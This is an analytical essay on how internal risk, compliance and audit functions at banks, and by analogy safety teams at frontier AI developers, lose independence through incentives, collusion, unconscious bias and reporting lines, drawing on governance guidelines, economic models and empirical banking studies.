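# Independence, Incentives and Capture of Internal Risk Functions, from Banks to AI Companies

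## What risk functions do and what their independence means

Companies that take risks usually pay people to watch those risks. Banks employ risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety officers and safety teams. These staff form a company's risk function, which identifies, measures and limits the risks that other staff take. Their position is odd because the company they check also hires them, pays them and can dismiss them, and the person whose plans they hold up is often more senior.

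Most of what we know about this problem comes from banking. Bank supervisors began to pay close attention to risk officers and risk committees after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, in which failures of risk management played a part. AI developers face the same problem with far less history to draw on, and it isn't clear how much of the banks' experience applies to them.

### One loan and one model release

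Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into three lines of defence, or three lines for short. The business units that take risk are the first line, the risk and compliance staff who oversee them are the second, and internal audit, which checks both, is the third. The scheme appears in *Corporate governance* (2026), draft guidelines for banks from the Basel Committee, the main international body of bank supervisors. The Committee released the draft for comment in February 2026, intending to reorganise older guidance without adding new expectations. The draft has no legal force.

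Suppose a lending officer wants to lend 50 million euros to a property developer. She and her department are the first line. They found the customer and will get credit for the income, but they are also responsible for the risk, which the Basel Committee expects them to assess and report. Before the bank makes the loan, risk staff in the second line independently estimate how much it would lose if the developer went under, and check whether it already has more property lending than its own limits allow. Compliance staff check that the loan breaks no laws, such as those on money laundering. Internal auditors take no part in the decision. A year later, they review this file and fifty others to test whether the lending department's figures were honest and whether the risk staff actually questioned them.

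Risk officers can easily go from questioning a decision to helping make it. At some banks the head of risk sits on the committee that approves loans. This lets them see early what the bank is taking on, but if they voted for a property loan in March, they will find it awkward to call it a bad one in October. The Basel Committee notes that some banks have found it better to give the head of risk only a veto on that committee, so that they can stop a loan without having to endorse one.

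The release of an AI model can go through the same stages, as Schuett (2022) describes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. The first line consists of the researchers and product managers who build the model, and ultimately of an executive such as the chief technology officer. They test the model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and want to ship it. A second line of risk, legal and compliance staff helps them, and also asks whether they tested for the dangers that matter and whether the results support a release. Internal auditors then examine the whole arrangement, including whether the tests measure what everybody thinks they measure and whether the company follows its own safety policy. One reason to have auditors is that, according to Schuett (2023) in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the people who run the tests during development are often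 the people building the model, and they have strong incentives to move quickly. They may play down a worrying result without noticing.

An important difference between the two cases is who bears most of the harm. If the property developer goes bankrupt, the bank loses money, so a risk officer who turned the loan down would have saved the bank from that loss. If a model helps somebody carry out an attack, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. Schuett observed in 2022 that the risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A team with that brief could be wholly independent and still overlook the harm to everyone else.

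It is hard to say how well the three lines work, though they are widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland put the share at 96% among financial institutions. But Schuett found no good study of whether the scheme as a whole reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers internal audit alone, and some of it is weak. One survey, of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, measured only how far managers thought risk had fallen. Critics also warn that risk staff may work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they pick up the same attitude to risk, and that they may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them.

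### Who runs the risk function, and whom they talk to

The chief risk officer (CRO) heads the risk management staff. The Basel Committee wants the CRO to have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue and, in principle, no second executive job such as chief financial officer. The CRO helps the board decide how much risk to accept, turns that decision into a limit for each business and checks that they keep to it. The head of compliance runs the staff who check that the bank obeys the law, its regulators and its own policies. In *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), an official summary from the Bank for International Settlements, compliance has a direct line to the board. The chief audit executive (CAE) heads internal audit. In Schuett's account, the CRO tells the directors how much risk the company is running, and the CAE tells them how far they can trust the CRO's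 report.

Two board committees receive these reports. The risk committee, which has a majority of independent directors, advises on how much risk the bank should accept and oversees the CRO. The audit committee, which has no executives on it, approves what the auditors will examine, reads their main reports and makes sure that management fixes the faults they find. The outside directors on both committees work part-time and get most of their information about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. An auditor who is independent of those executives is therefore valuable to these directors.

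AI developers have posts and teams that do some of this work. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its safety policy. Schuett, writing in 2024, cited OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. He saw no sign in public information that the leading developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function of the kind banks have.

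### Independence, objectivity, authority, competence

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the rulebook of the auditors' worldwide professional body, defines independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair" the audit function's ability to do its work without bias, and objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude". Independence therefore concerns an auditor's place in the organisation, while objectivity concerns the auditor's state of mind. IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Independence and Objectivity*, a factsheet for beginners, makes the same distinction. The distinction was less clear in the 2017 wording, which the Institute's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) sets beside the new one. The 2017 definition of objectivity included a requirement, since dropped, that auditors not subordinate their judgment to others, and whether they can meet it depends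 a good deal on what those others can do to them.

For comparing companies, it is more useful to define a function as independent to the extent that its place in the organisation keeps it free from control by those it oversees. The word "conditions" is broader and could cover almost anything, including a bad boss or poor sleep.

A CAE who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury department, which the same officer runs, is not independent. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives this arrangement as an example of impairment. She may still judge objectively, for example by reporting in writing that the treasury has breached its limits. The reverse case, independence without objectivity, is harder to spot. Suppose a CRO reports only to the board, and only the board can dismiss him, but until last year he ran property lending and he now reviews loans that he brought in.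 Nobody is pressuring him, but he already thinks they are good loans. The Basel Committee accepts that staff may move between business and risk posts, but says that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run.

Authority, in the sense of being heeded, is distinct from independence. The Basel Committee asks that a risk function have "stature, independence, resources and access to the board", but a function can have independence and board access without stature. A risk officer might have a secure post and a standing invitation to the boardroom, while the directors politely note and file the officer's warnings. A safety lead at an AI company might report to the head of research and have no protection, yet have stopped two releases because the head of research trusts her. On most days the safety lead is the better check, but her authority depends on that trust, and a new head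 of research could quickly withdraw it.

Independence and competence are hard to combine, at least for AI. The Institute defines competence as knowledge, skills and abilities. Suppose a retired judge oversees model releases. He owns no shares, has no friends at the company and serves a fixed term. He reads a report that the model shows no dangerous abilities, but he can't see that the testers barely tried to draw them out. The engineer who designed the tests would quickly see it, but she works for the person who wants the release. Schuett notes in a later paper that few people know both AI and internal audit. A company that argues for oversight by insiders because outsiders wouldn't understand the work may be making excuses, but it may also be right.

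### Capture

Schuett lists capture by senior management as one of the limits of internal audit. He says auditors are independent on paper, but in practice executives often find informal ways to influence them. He doesn't define capture. Here it means that an overseer still exists formally but serves the interests of those it oversees. Capture doesn't require bribery. Collusion, in which one side trades its silence for the other's favours, is one route to it, and a slow drift of judgment is another.

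Capture can look like weakness or honest agreement. Suppose the property loan described earlier went through at three banks. At the first, the risk function was weak. The risk officer objected but the head of lending overruled her, or she had four hundred files and two assistants and never reviewed the loan. At the second, the risk officer did the sums, found the loan sound and honestly agreed with the business. At the third, the captured risk officer saw that the loan would break the limit on property lending and wrote a memo explaining why the limit should not apply this time. The three officers differ in how they would have handled a bad loan. The honest one would have refused it, the weak one would have missed it or lost the argument, and the captured one would have found a reason to approve it.

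Weak and captured risk functions need different remedies, because more staff and power help a weak function but only add weight to a captured one's approvals.

An outsider, however, sees three approvals. Counting refusals doesn't help much, because a good risk function teaches the business not to bring it hopeless proposals and so seldom has to refuse anything. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest function approves 95% of what reaches it and a captured one approves everything. The honest one will then approve twenty proposals in a row about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). An outsider who initially thought capture and honesty equally likely should, after seeing twenty straight approvals, put the chance of capture at about 74%. That only justifies suspicion, and an AI developer that releases a few major models a year would need several years to produce even that much evidence.

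Results are little better as a guide, since sound loans can go bad and reckless ones can be repaid. The evidence that would settle the matter is in drafts, side conversations and withdrawn objections. Bank supervisors can see more than the public, because the Basel Committee expects boards to keep records, including dissenting opinions, and to show them to the supervisor on request. But the minutes won't show an objection that a risk officer decided not to raise at the meeting.

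### Seven levers

Outsiders who can't assess a risk function's judgments can still look at who has power over the people making them. Seven things can give the business that power.

| Lever | How it works on a risk officer |
|---|---|
| Superior | The executive whose decisions she questions also directs and assesses her work. |
| Pay | Her bonus grows with the profits of the business she checks. |
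| Removal | Somebody she has crossed can dismiss her or abolish her post. |
| Other duties | She also does a job that she ought to be checking. |
| Location | She works among the traders or researchers and comes to see things as they do. |
| Next job | She hopes for a post in management, and the people she audits will have a say in it. |
| Shareholding | Part of her wealth is in the company's shares, so a delay that hurts the company costs her money. |

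The Institute of Internal Auditors' own list of situations that may impair independence overlaps with this one on superiors and other duties. It also includes management actions against the function as a whole, such as cutting its budget until it can't do its job, narrowing the scope of an audit that the board has already approved, restricting access to data and people, or pressing auditors to change their findings. These actions at least leave traces, and the Institute requires the CAE to tell the board about them.

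Some of the seven levers work only when someone uses them deliberately. An executive has to decide to dismiss a risk officer or cut her bonus, and the officer may be able to prove it afterwards. Location and shareholding influence risk officers without anyone intending it, which makes them harder to notice and forbid. The usual remedy, having the CRO report directly to the board, doesn't remove these influences either. It protects him from the head of lending, but if he holds a large block of shares, he could still lose money by refusing a loan.

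## Why overseers give way: incentives and unconscious bias

Economists and psychologists give different reasons why a risk officer gives way to the people she oversees. In the economists' models, she sees the truth and accepts something in return for hiding it. Many psychologists doubt that she sees it. An outsider can't easily tell these failures apart, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

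### A bargain over bad news

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model in a 1986 article, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A principal, who owns the business or acts for its owners as a board does, hires a supervisor to watch the agent who runs it. The agent knows things that the principal doesn't, and the supervisor sometimes finds them out. The agent then has a reason to buy her silence. The principal can foresee this and has to reward her more for honesty than the agent would for silence.

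Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, works through a simple version. The manager knows whether his business is easy or hard to run. If it is easy, he wants the owners to think it is hard, so that they accept modest profits and he can collect his pay for less effort. An internal auditor investigates and sometimes finds proof. She can suppress the proof but can't forge it, so the manager need not fear a false report. Because they must arrange any favour in secret, one that costs him *t* is worth only *kt* to her, where *k* is at most 1.

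The same reasoning applies to a hidden loss. A head of trading who would forfeit 10 million euros in bonus and future pay if the board heard of a loss on his books would give up to 10 million to keep it quiet. He can't send the risk officer money, but he can praise her to the chief executive, back a bigger budget for her team or find her a well-paid job on the trading floor. If such favours are worth to her 20% of what they cost him, his best offer is worth 2 million to her. The board must therefore make honest reporting worth at least 2 million to her, through a bonus, a promotion or the prospect of keeping a good job that she would lose by staying silent.

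The board still gains from having her. If she finds such losses half the time, the board pays the 2 million reward in those cases and 10 million in undeserved pay in the rest, an average of 6 million. Without her it would pay 10 million every time, so she saves it 4 million on average, before her salary. But if favours reached her at their full value, the board would have to pay 10 million for an honest report and would save nothing by employing her. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) reach a similar conclusion for companies that can't commit in advance to auditing. They find that an auditor can be useless if others can compromise her independence fairly easily, and that even very stiff sanctions on fraud don't help.

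Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, show that punishing a manager more harshly makes an overseer's silence more valuable to him. If the head of trading stands to lose 30 million, he can offer the risk officer favours worth 6 million, and the board has to match them. In their model, auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, but they conclude that the board should still stop short of the greatest possible deterrence, even if punishment and auditing cost it nothing.

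They also compare two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing in their model but may collude, while external auditors cost money and never collude. The best contract may send in the external auditors at random. Suppose they come one year in four and always find the loss. Hiding it is now worth 7.5 million to the head of trading, and his favours are worth at most 1.5 million to the risk officer. If she would also lose a job worth 2 million to her when they discovered her silence, then silence costs her another 500,000 on average, and a reward of 1 million is enough to keep her honest. The company pays for the external auditors only one year in four.

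Real external auditors can be captured too, since the companies they audit are also their customers. So neither internal nor external auditors are always the better choice. Suzuki (2025), in *Collusion, shading, internal and external auditing in the simple hierarchical agency*, makes the choice depend on how accurate each kind is, how easily each colludes and what each costs.

### When an independent risk manager fails

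A risk manager can also fail without any secret deal. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader who picks one of two assets and a risk manager who approves or refuses the purchase. The assets are worth the same on average, but the riskier one pays more when it succeeds and loses more when it fails. The trader earns a bonus on a success and loses nothing on a failure, so she leans towards the riskier asset. Before she chooses, both see some evidence about which asset will succeed. The risk manager then learns how much it would cost the bank to tie up capital in the purchase, and approves only if his own expected reward exceeds that cost.

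As a hypothetical example, suppose the evidence favours the safer asset and is right 60% of the time. The trader earns 1 million if the safer asset succeeds and 2 million if the riskier one does. The risk manager earns 500,000 if either succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1 million. The risk manager then approves the safer asset 30% of the time and the riskier one 20% of the time. The trader expects 180,000 from proposing the safer asset (0.3 × 0.6 × 1 million) and 160,000 from proposing the riskier one (0.2 × 0.4 × 2 million), so she proposes the safer one.

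| Situation | Trader's expected gain, safer asset | Trader's expected gain, riskier asset |
|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Risk manager earns the same for either success | 180,000 | 160,000 |
| Trader's bonus on the riskier asset rises to 3 million | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| Risk manager earns 750,000 if the riskier asset succeeds | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| Trader offers the risk manager a favour worth 300,000 for approving the riskier asset | 180,000 | 250,000 |

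The trader proposes the safer asset only in the second row. She expects the risk manager to refuse a bad proposal more often there, so he improves her choice without having to refuse one. In the third row, the trader has so much to gain that even a small chance of approval is worth taking, although the risk manager's pay and position are unchanged. Landier and colleagues show that riskier assets have the same effect, so a risk function that worked well in one market may stop working in another even if the organisation chart stays the same.

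Poor evidence does similar damage. If the evidence in the example were right only 55% of the time, the trader would expect about 203,000 from the riskier asset and 151,000 from the safer one. This could be a problem for AI developers, whose tests for dangerous abilities are much newer than banks' methods for measuring credit risk.

The bank can counter the trader's bias by charging more for capital when a purchase goes against the evidence. In the model, a high enough charge always works. In practice, the bank usually bases the charge on market prices, which may be too low just when traders are taking the biggest risks. Landier and colleagues cite the Swiss bank UBS, which acknowledged in 2008 that it had passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for how they used it.

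The favour in the last row of the table could be a job on the trading floor. As an example of collusion, Landier and colleagues point to Société Générale, a French bank that lost 7.7 billion dollars through a trader's fraud. The bank's own inquiry in 2008 mentioned "internal collusion" by an employee in the middle office, which checks trades. That is evidence that collusion happens, but not that anybody offered a career in return for it. We can use these models to work out what follows if overseers weigh up offers in this way, but not how often they do.

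### Bias without a bargain

The models also assume that the overseer knows what she is hiding. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. On this view, a risk officer who approves a bad loan may sincerely believe the reasons she gives in her memo.

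One explanation is that people think more easily of arguments for their own side. A safety researcher who spends a month helping a product team make the case for a release will have that case ready when she is later asked to judge the release, but will have to search for the case against it. She may also dislike the thought that she argued for something she doesn't believe, and the easiest way to relieve that discomfort is to start believing it.

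Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. For the first they recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms; nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an investor who was thinking of putting money into it. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's 21% (p = .037). They also valued the company's figures more favourably, but Moore and colleagues report that gap as not significant, at p = .081. (The test statistic printed beside it implies about .046, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

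An eight-point gap from one line of instructions is notable, particularly because these auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But the experiment doesn't separate bias from deliberate choice. Some auditors may have thought an investor wanted a stricter standard and knowingly applied one.

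The second experiment was designed to separate deliberate slanting from unconscious bias. The researchers put 112 people, mostly young and not auditors, into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The buyer and seller negotiated over a fictitious company, using their agents' advice. Each agent also gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, which the client never saw. Agents were told to be as impartial as possible and earned an extra 3 dollars if their estimate came within 3 million dollars of the 14 million set by a panel of eight professors. An agent who had only been slanting advice to please the client should have stopped doing so in this estimate. The private estimates averaged 17.6 million dollars among the sellers' agents and 9.8 million among the buyers' agents.

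The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about 130,000 dollars, but their estimates were 4.2 million dollars below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat 9 dollars, some earned more as the price moved in their client's favour, and some received whatever the client chose to give them afterwards. The form of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates, and even those on the flat fee were biased, but it did affect what agents said in public. Agents who hoped for a reward from the client endorsed the client's figure unchanged only 17% of the time, against about half in the other groups, and two-thirds of the changes they suggested made the claim bolder.

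The experiment can't rule out an effect of pay on judgement. Its 56 agents were spread over two sides and three kinds of pay, so each group had about nine people, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the sums were small. Experiments on variable pay with people who do the job would be a better test. But the result does show that flat pay alone doesn't necessarily make an overseer impartial.

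In the third experiment, with another 112 people, all the agents received a flat 9 dollars and the researchers varied how well they knew their clients. The private estimates again differed by side, at 16.5 million for one and 11.3 million for the other. Agents who had never met their clients leaned towards them by 1.4 million on average, compared with 3.5 million for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .11). The agents could also bet that their estimates were within 1.5 million of the professors'. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

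There are two main reasons for caution. Every agent in the second and third experiments took a side, so there was no neutral group of agents to compare them with, only the professors. Also, an agent who had just told a client that the company was worth 20 million may have given a similar figure in private to seem consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. I think they're right, but that pressure would make the private estimates a poorer guide to what people believe.

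### Who stays

A team can become captured even if nobody in it makes a deal or changes their mind. Suppose a risk team has 100 people, half of them sceptical of the business and half inclined to trust it. Each year 30% of the sceptics leave, tired of losing arguments, while only 10% of the others do. The company replaces everyone who leaves with equal numbers of both kinds. The share of sceptics falls to a third after five years and to a quarter in the long run. If hiring managers prefer agreeable colleagues, so that only one recruit in four is a sceptic, the long-run share falls to 10%.

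Everyone who remains is sincere. An investigator who interviewed them would find no favours or pressure, and each might pass any test of objectivity, because they held these opinions before they arrived. The numbers in this example are invented, and real departures are harder to interpret. Sceptics may leave for better pay, or because they were wrong too often and colleagues stopped listening to them.

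### Reputation, professional norms and long acquaintance

An overseer who cares about her reputation may refuse favours that the simple model predicts she would accept, because she may never work in risk management again if her silence is discovered. But a 10% chance of losing a career worth 5 million is an expected loss of only 500,000, which doesn't outweigh favours worth 2 million. To match them, the career would have to be worth 20 million or the chance of discovery would have to be 40%. Bad loans and unsafe products often take years to come to light, and she may have left by then.

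Some accounting scholars similarly object to the bias account, arguing that the threat of lawsuits gives auditors enough reason to report the truth. None of the participants in the three experiments faced this threat. Moore and colleagues answer that a lawsuit is distant and unlikely, whereas the client is present, and that a penalty can't make people correct a bias they don't know they have. This seems a fair reply for small biases, but it is less convincing where the threat leads a firm to add procedures, such as a second reviewer, that work whether or not the first reviewer notices her own bias.

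Professional norms also complicate the bargain model, because many auditors would refuse a favour without any reward. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both kinds for refusing a bribe. Tolerating some collusion can then be cheaper. In the earlier example, a reward costs the board 2 million each time, while a hidden loss costs it 10 million. If fewer than one risk officer in five would accept the favours, the board saves money by offering no reward, before counting losses from managers who would grow bolder as a result.

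That calculation changes when other people bear some of the harm. If a dangerous AI model does 10 million worth of damage and only 3 million of it falls on the developer, a 2 million reward pays for itself only if more than two in three overseers would otherwise keep quiet. Tirole's principal wants the truth because the truth saves it money, so a board that expects outsiders to bear most of the damage has less reason to pay for the truth.

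Long acquaintance between overseers and the people they oversee makes collusion more reliable but also easier to detect. A head of trading can't sign a contract promising a risk officer a job in exchange for silence, and if they deal with each other only once, the officer would be foolish to rely on an informal promise. If they work together for ten years, each can punish the other for a broken promise, so favours become more reliable and therefore worth more. But ten years of favours also leave more evidence for an auditor to find.

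### How to tell them apart

If a risk officer has agreed to go easy on the business in return for some benefit, her private opinion is harsher than the one she signs. She should reveal it if given a large enough reward for honesty or a confidential channel to the board, and she should be more likely to stay silent when the business has more to hide. If she is biased instead, her private and signed opinions agree, and a reward changes little. A company could test which is happening by asking its risk staff for confidential forecasts of how loans or products will turn out, then comparing them with the official ratings, with forecasts from people outside the business, and eventually with the results.

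The board can deter bargains by raising the reward for reporting bad news, making favours harder to deliver or sending in outsiders at random. To counter bias, it has to remove the risk officer's stake in the answer. Moore and colleagues suspect that ending partisan allegiances may be the only cure. A risk officer would then not help make the case for a product she will later judge, answer to its sponsor or hold shares that rise when it ships. A flat salary removes only part of her stake, as the agents on the flat fee showed.

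Neither remedy will bring back sceptics who have already left. The board would need to find out who has left the risk team, what they objected to and who chose their successors.

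## Whom the heads of risk and internal audit report to

A board can reward a risk officer for reporting bad news, or find out why the sceptics on her team left, only if it has some contact with her that doesn't go through the executives she checks. Whether it has that contact depends largely on whom she reports to.

The head of risk or internal audit reports functionally to the body that sets the function's mandate, appoints and pays her, and receives her findings. She reports administratively to whoever handles day-to-day matters such as expenses and leave. The Institute of Internal Auditors, in *About the profession frequently asked questions*, recommends that internal audit report both to management and to the organisation's most senior oversight group. A company might follow this advice by having the audit committee appoint the chief audit executive and read her reports, while the finance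 chief approves her travel claims.

The division can be less clear in practice. If the committee sets the CAE's pay once a year and relies on an appraisal the finance chief wrote, he has a large say in what she earns, even though on paper she reports to him only administratively.

### What a reporting line controls

Whoever appoints the head of risk can choose someone unlikely to challenge them. A risk committee has little influence over the choice if it only approves the chief executive's sole nominee, and much more if it interviews several candidates.

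Whoever writes the head of risk's appraisal decides whether delaying a product counts as doing her job or as failing to cooperate. Directors are poorly placed to judge this because they spend little time with her. If a board committee meets six times a year for three hours and gives her a third of the time, it sees her for six hours a year, while the chief executive may see her for that long in a fortnight.

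Budget cuts can weaken a risk function even if nobody interferes with its findings. Suppose 40 risk staff review 200 products a year, or five each. If the chief executive cuts the team to 25, each person has to review eight and can spend less than two-thirds as long on each product. Their reports will still look complete but will probably contain fewer unwelcome findings.

A CRO may attend every board meeting and still be unable to say much if the chief executive edits her papers beforehand and sits beside her while she presents them. A right to meet directors without executives present helps, but it works best if the committee routinely sees her alone at the end of every meeting. The chief executive then can't tell which of those conversations were about him, whereas he would take a special request for a private meeting as a sign that something is wrong.

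Executives use such powers against auditors. *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), from the Wisconsin School of Business, describes a survey of about 500 North American chief audit executives by Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte. Nearly 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding. About 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and nearly 32% said they had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else. The pressure ranged from cuts in staff and budgets to threats of dismissal and physical threats.

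"At least once" may cover a long career, and the percentages don't show how many CAEs gave way. Some managers who asked for a change may have been correcting a real mistake. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that such pressure is rare. Rittenberg and Miller's advice to auditors included building strong relationships with the audit committee and the board, which assumes that auditors will find it easier to be frank with directors than with managers.

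### Finance chief, chief executive or board

Before the 2007–2008 crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer. Their head of risk usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy, according to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). This has some logic, because a finance chief understands the figures and doesn't run the trading floor. But finance chiefs have earnings targets to meet, and any warning from the head of risk has to pass through them before it reaches the chief executive. The conflict is sharper for a chief audit executive, who tests the accounts that the finance chief prepares.

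A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive has more rank and hears about plans sooner. If the head of trading ignores a limit, the chief executive can order him to sell the position that afternoon. The arrangement fails when the chief executive is behind the risky plan. At an AI developer, for example, a safety lead could rely on the chief executive's support against an impatient product manager, but probably not if the chief executive had already promised investors a release date.

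Reporting to the board solves that problem but creates others. Directors are part-time, so they can't settle everyday disputes as they arise. The chief risk officer also needs traders or researchers to tell her what they are planning, and they may stop if they see her as the board's informer.

A board may not want less risk than the chief executive does. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a higher share of independent directors tended to have worse share returns in the crisis, though the link was statistically significant in only some tests. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, and that risks which looked profitable at the time turned out badly. A CRO who took her objections to such a board might have found that the directors agreed with the chief executive.

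A CRO who reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee can work with the chief executive every day and still take a dispute to the committee without breaking the chain of command. But each may assume the other is dealing with a problem. If they disagree about her, the one who controls her budget and appraisal is likely to win.

### The American rule

In the United States, the largest banks must use a dual reporting line. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, requires the CRO to "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The rule applies to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with assets of $100 billion or more. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) for some smaller bank holding companies, and in its online edition, the eCFR, for certain owners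 of savings and loan associations.

The eCFR requires the CRO for a foreign bank's American operations to work in the United States and report to both the US risk committee and the bank's global CRO or an equivalent official. That executive may be far away, but is at least likely to be another risk officer with no American sales target to meet.

The main rule requires the committee to meet at least once a quarter, keep full records and review a report from the CRO each time. Its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years or belong to the immediate family of a recent executive. The CRO must tell the committee about emerging risks and failures of risk management, and the company must pay her in a way consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

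The rule is much less specific about the committee's powers over the CRO. It requires the company to appoint a CRO, but doesn't require the committee to choose her, appraise her, set her budget or meet her privately. Nothing in that section would stop a bank from letting its chief executive pick the CRO, write her appraisal and attend all her meetings with the directors. Quarterly reports also suit a loan book better than a product launch, because an AI developer that copied the rule could plan and release a model between two meetings.

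Even a CRO with a good reporting line to the board can pass on only what people lower down have reported. *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer*, an article in the trade magazine Bank Director, notes that JPMorgan Chase already had a CRO and a board risk committee in 2012, when it lost 6 billion dollars through a flawed trading strategy. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chairman and chief executive, told a Senate committee that the London-based investment office behind the trades had misinformed senior management. The office had its own CRO and risk management structure. Dimon had an interest in blaming the office, but if his account is right, a better reporting line between the group's CRO and the board would not have helped much by itself. The board would also have needed to know whom the office's CRO reported to.

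### Banks whose CRO reported to the board

Aebi and colleagues also tested whether the reporting line made a difference in the crisis. They collected data on 372 American banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, but could determine whom the CRO reported to at only 85, mostly the larger ones. They checked a random sample of 25 of the other banks, and none had published enough information to tell. Among the 85, the CRO reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six.

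The table shows how these two small groups did compared with the other 72 banks, after allowing for differences in size, capital, lending, ownership and board make-up. The figures are in percentage points.

| Measure of performance | CRO reports to the board | CRO reports to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | +24.1 | −27.8 |
| The same, also allowing for the bank's share return in the 1998 crisis (75 banks) | +29.4 | −31.5 |
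| Profits in 2007 and 2008 as a share of 2006 equity | +9.5 | −16.6 |

The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value. Taken literally, the first row means that a reporting line to the board prevented nearly all of that loss and one to the chief executive doubled it. Those are large effects to attribute to a reporting line.

The results are statistically significant but very imprecise. The test statistics imply that the benefit of reporting to the board could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 points, and the harm from reporting to the chief executive anywhere from almost nothing to 55. In a group of only seven banks, one bank whose shares did 70 points better than expected would raise the group's average by 10.

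If a higher reporting line made banks safer, the six banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive should have done better than the other 72, many of which probably had no CRO, or only a head of risk under the finance chief. They did worse, and one possible explanation is that banks appointed a powerful CRO because they were already taking unusual risks.

Aebi and colleagues reduced the problem of reverse causation by using reporting lines from before the crisis, since losses in 2008 can't have changed an arrangement made in 2006. But a cautious board might both ask to hear from the CRO directly and keep the bank out of risky mortgages, in which case the reporting line would only reflect the board's caution. Economists often deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects the arrangement but has no other connection with the result. Aebi and colleagues say no valid one exists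 for their question.

Share returns are also a limited measure because they leave out harm to people outside the company. Aebi and colleagues accept that their preferred arrangement, in which the CRO ranks equally with the chief executive and both report to the board, may cost a bank some profit in ordinary years.

### An index of risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had far more data. They studied 72 bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007, over the years from 1995 to 2010. They scored each company every year on a Risk Management Index built from six facts:

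- whether it had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined these facts with a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to go together, so they didn't have to decide which mattered most. The reporting line isn't one of the six, so the index measures how much standing the CRO had and how active the committee was, but not whom the CRO answered to.

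Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher had a tail risk 5.4% lower the following year, which would bring the average fall down to about 4.4%. When they compared each company with itself over time, the reduction was larger but still modest, at 13.2%, which would bring the average fall down to about 4.1%.

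The differences were larger in the crisis. Companies with a score one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had a tail risk about 11% lower in 2007 and 2008, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average. The second figure is probably so large because average profits were low in those years, and Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects. High-scoring companies also seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the link was no longer significant after accounting for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many.

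Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether a bank's culture might determine both its risks and its controls, or whether a bank in danger might strengthen its controls in response. They found that the banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, did not strengthen their risk functions afterward more than other banks did, which fits the cultural explanation better. Comparing each company with itself helps rule out a fixed culture as the cause, because a culture that never changes can't explain why the same company's tail risk fell after its score rose.

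A company might still decide to cut its risks and promote its CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli did find an instrument to address this possibility, the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other companies of similar size. The reforms of a bank's peers may influence its own controls, but in their view should not directly affect its risk years later. High scores were still associated with lower tail risk when they used this instrument.

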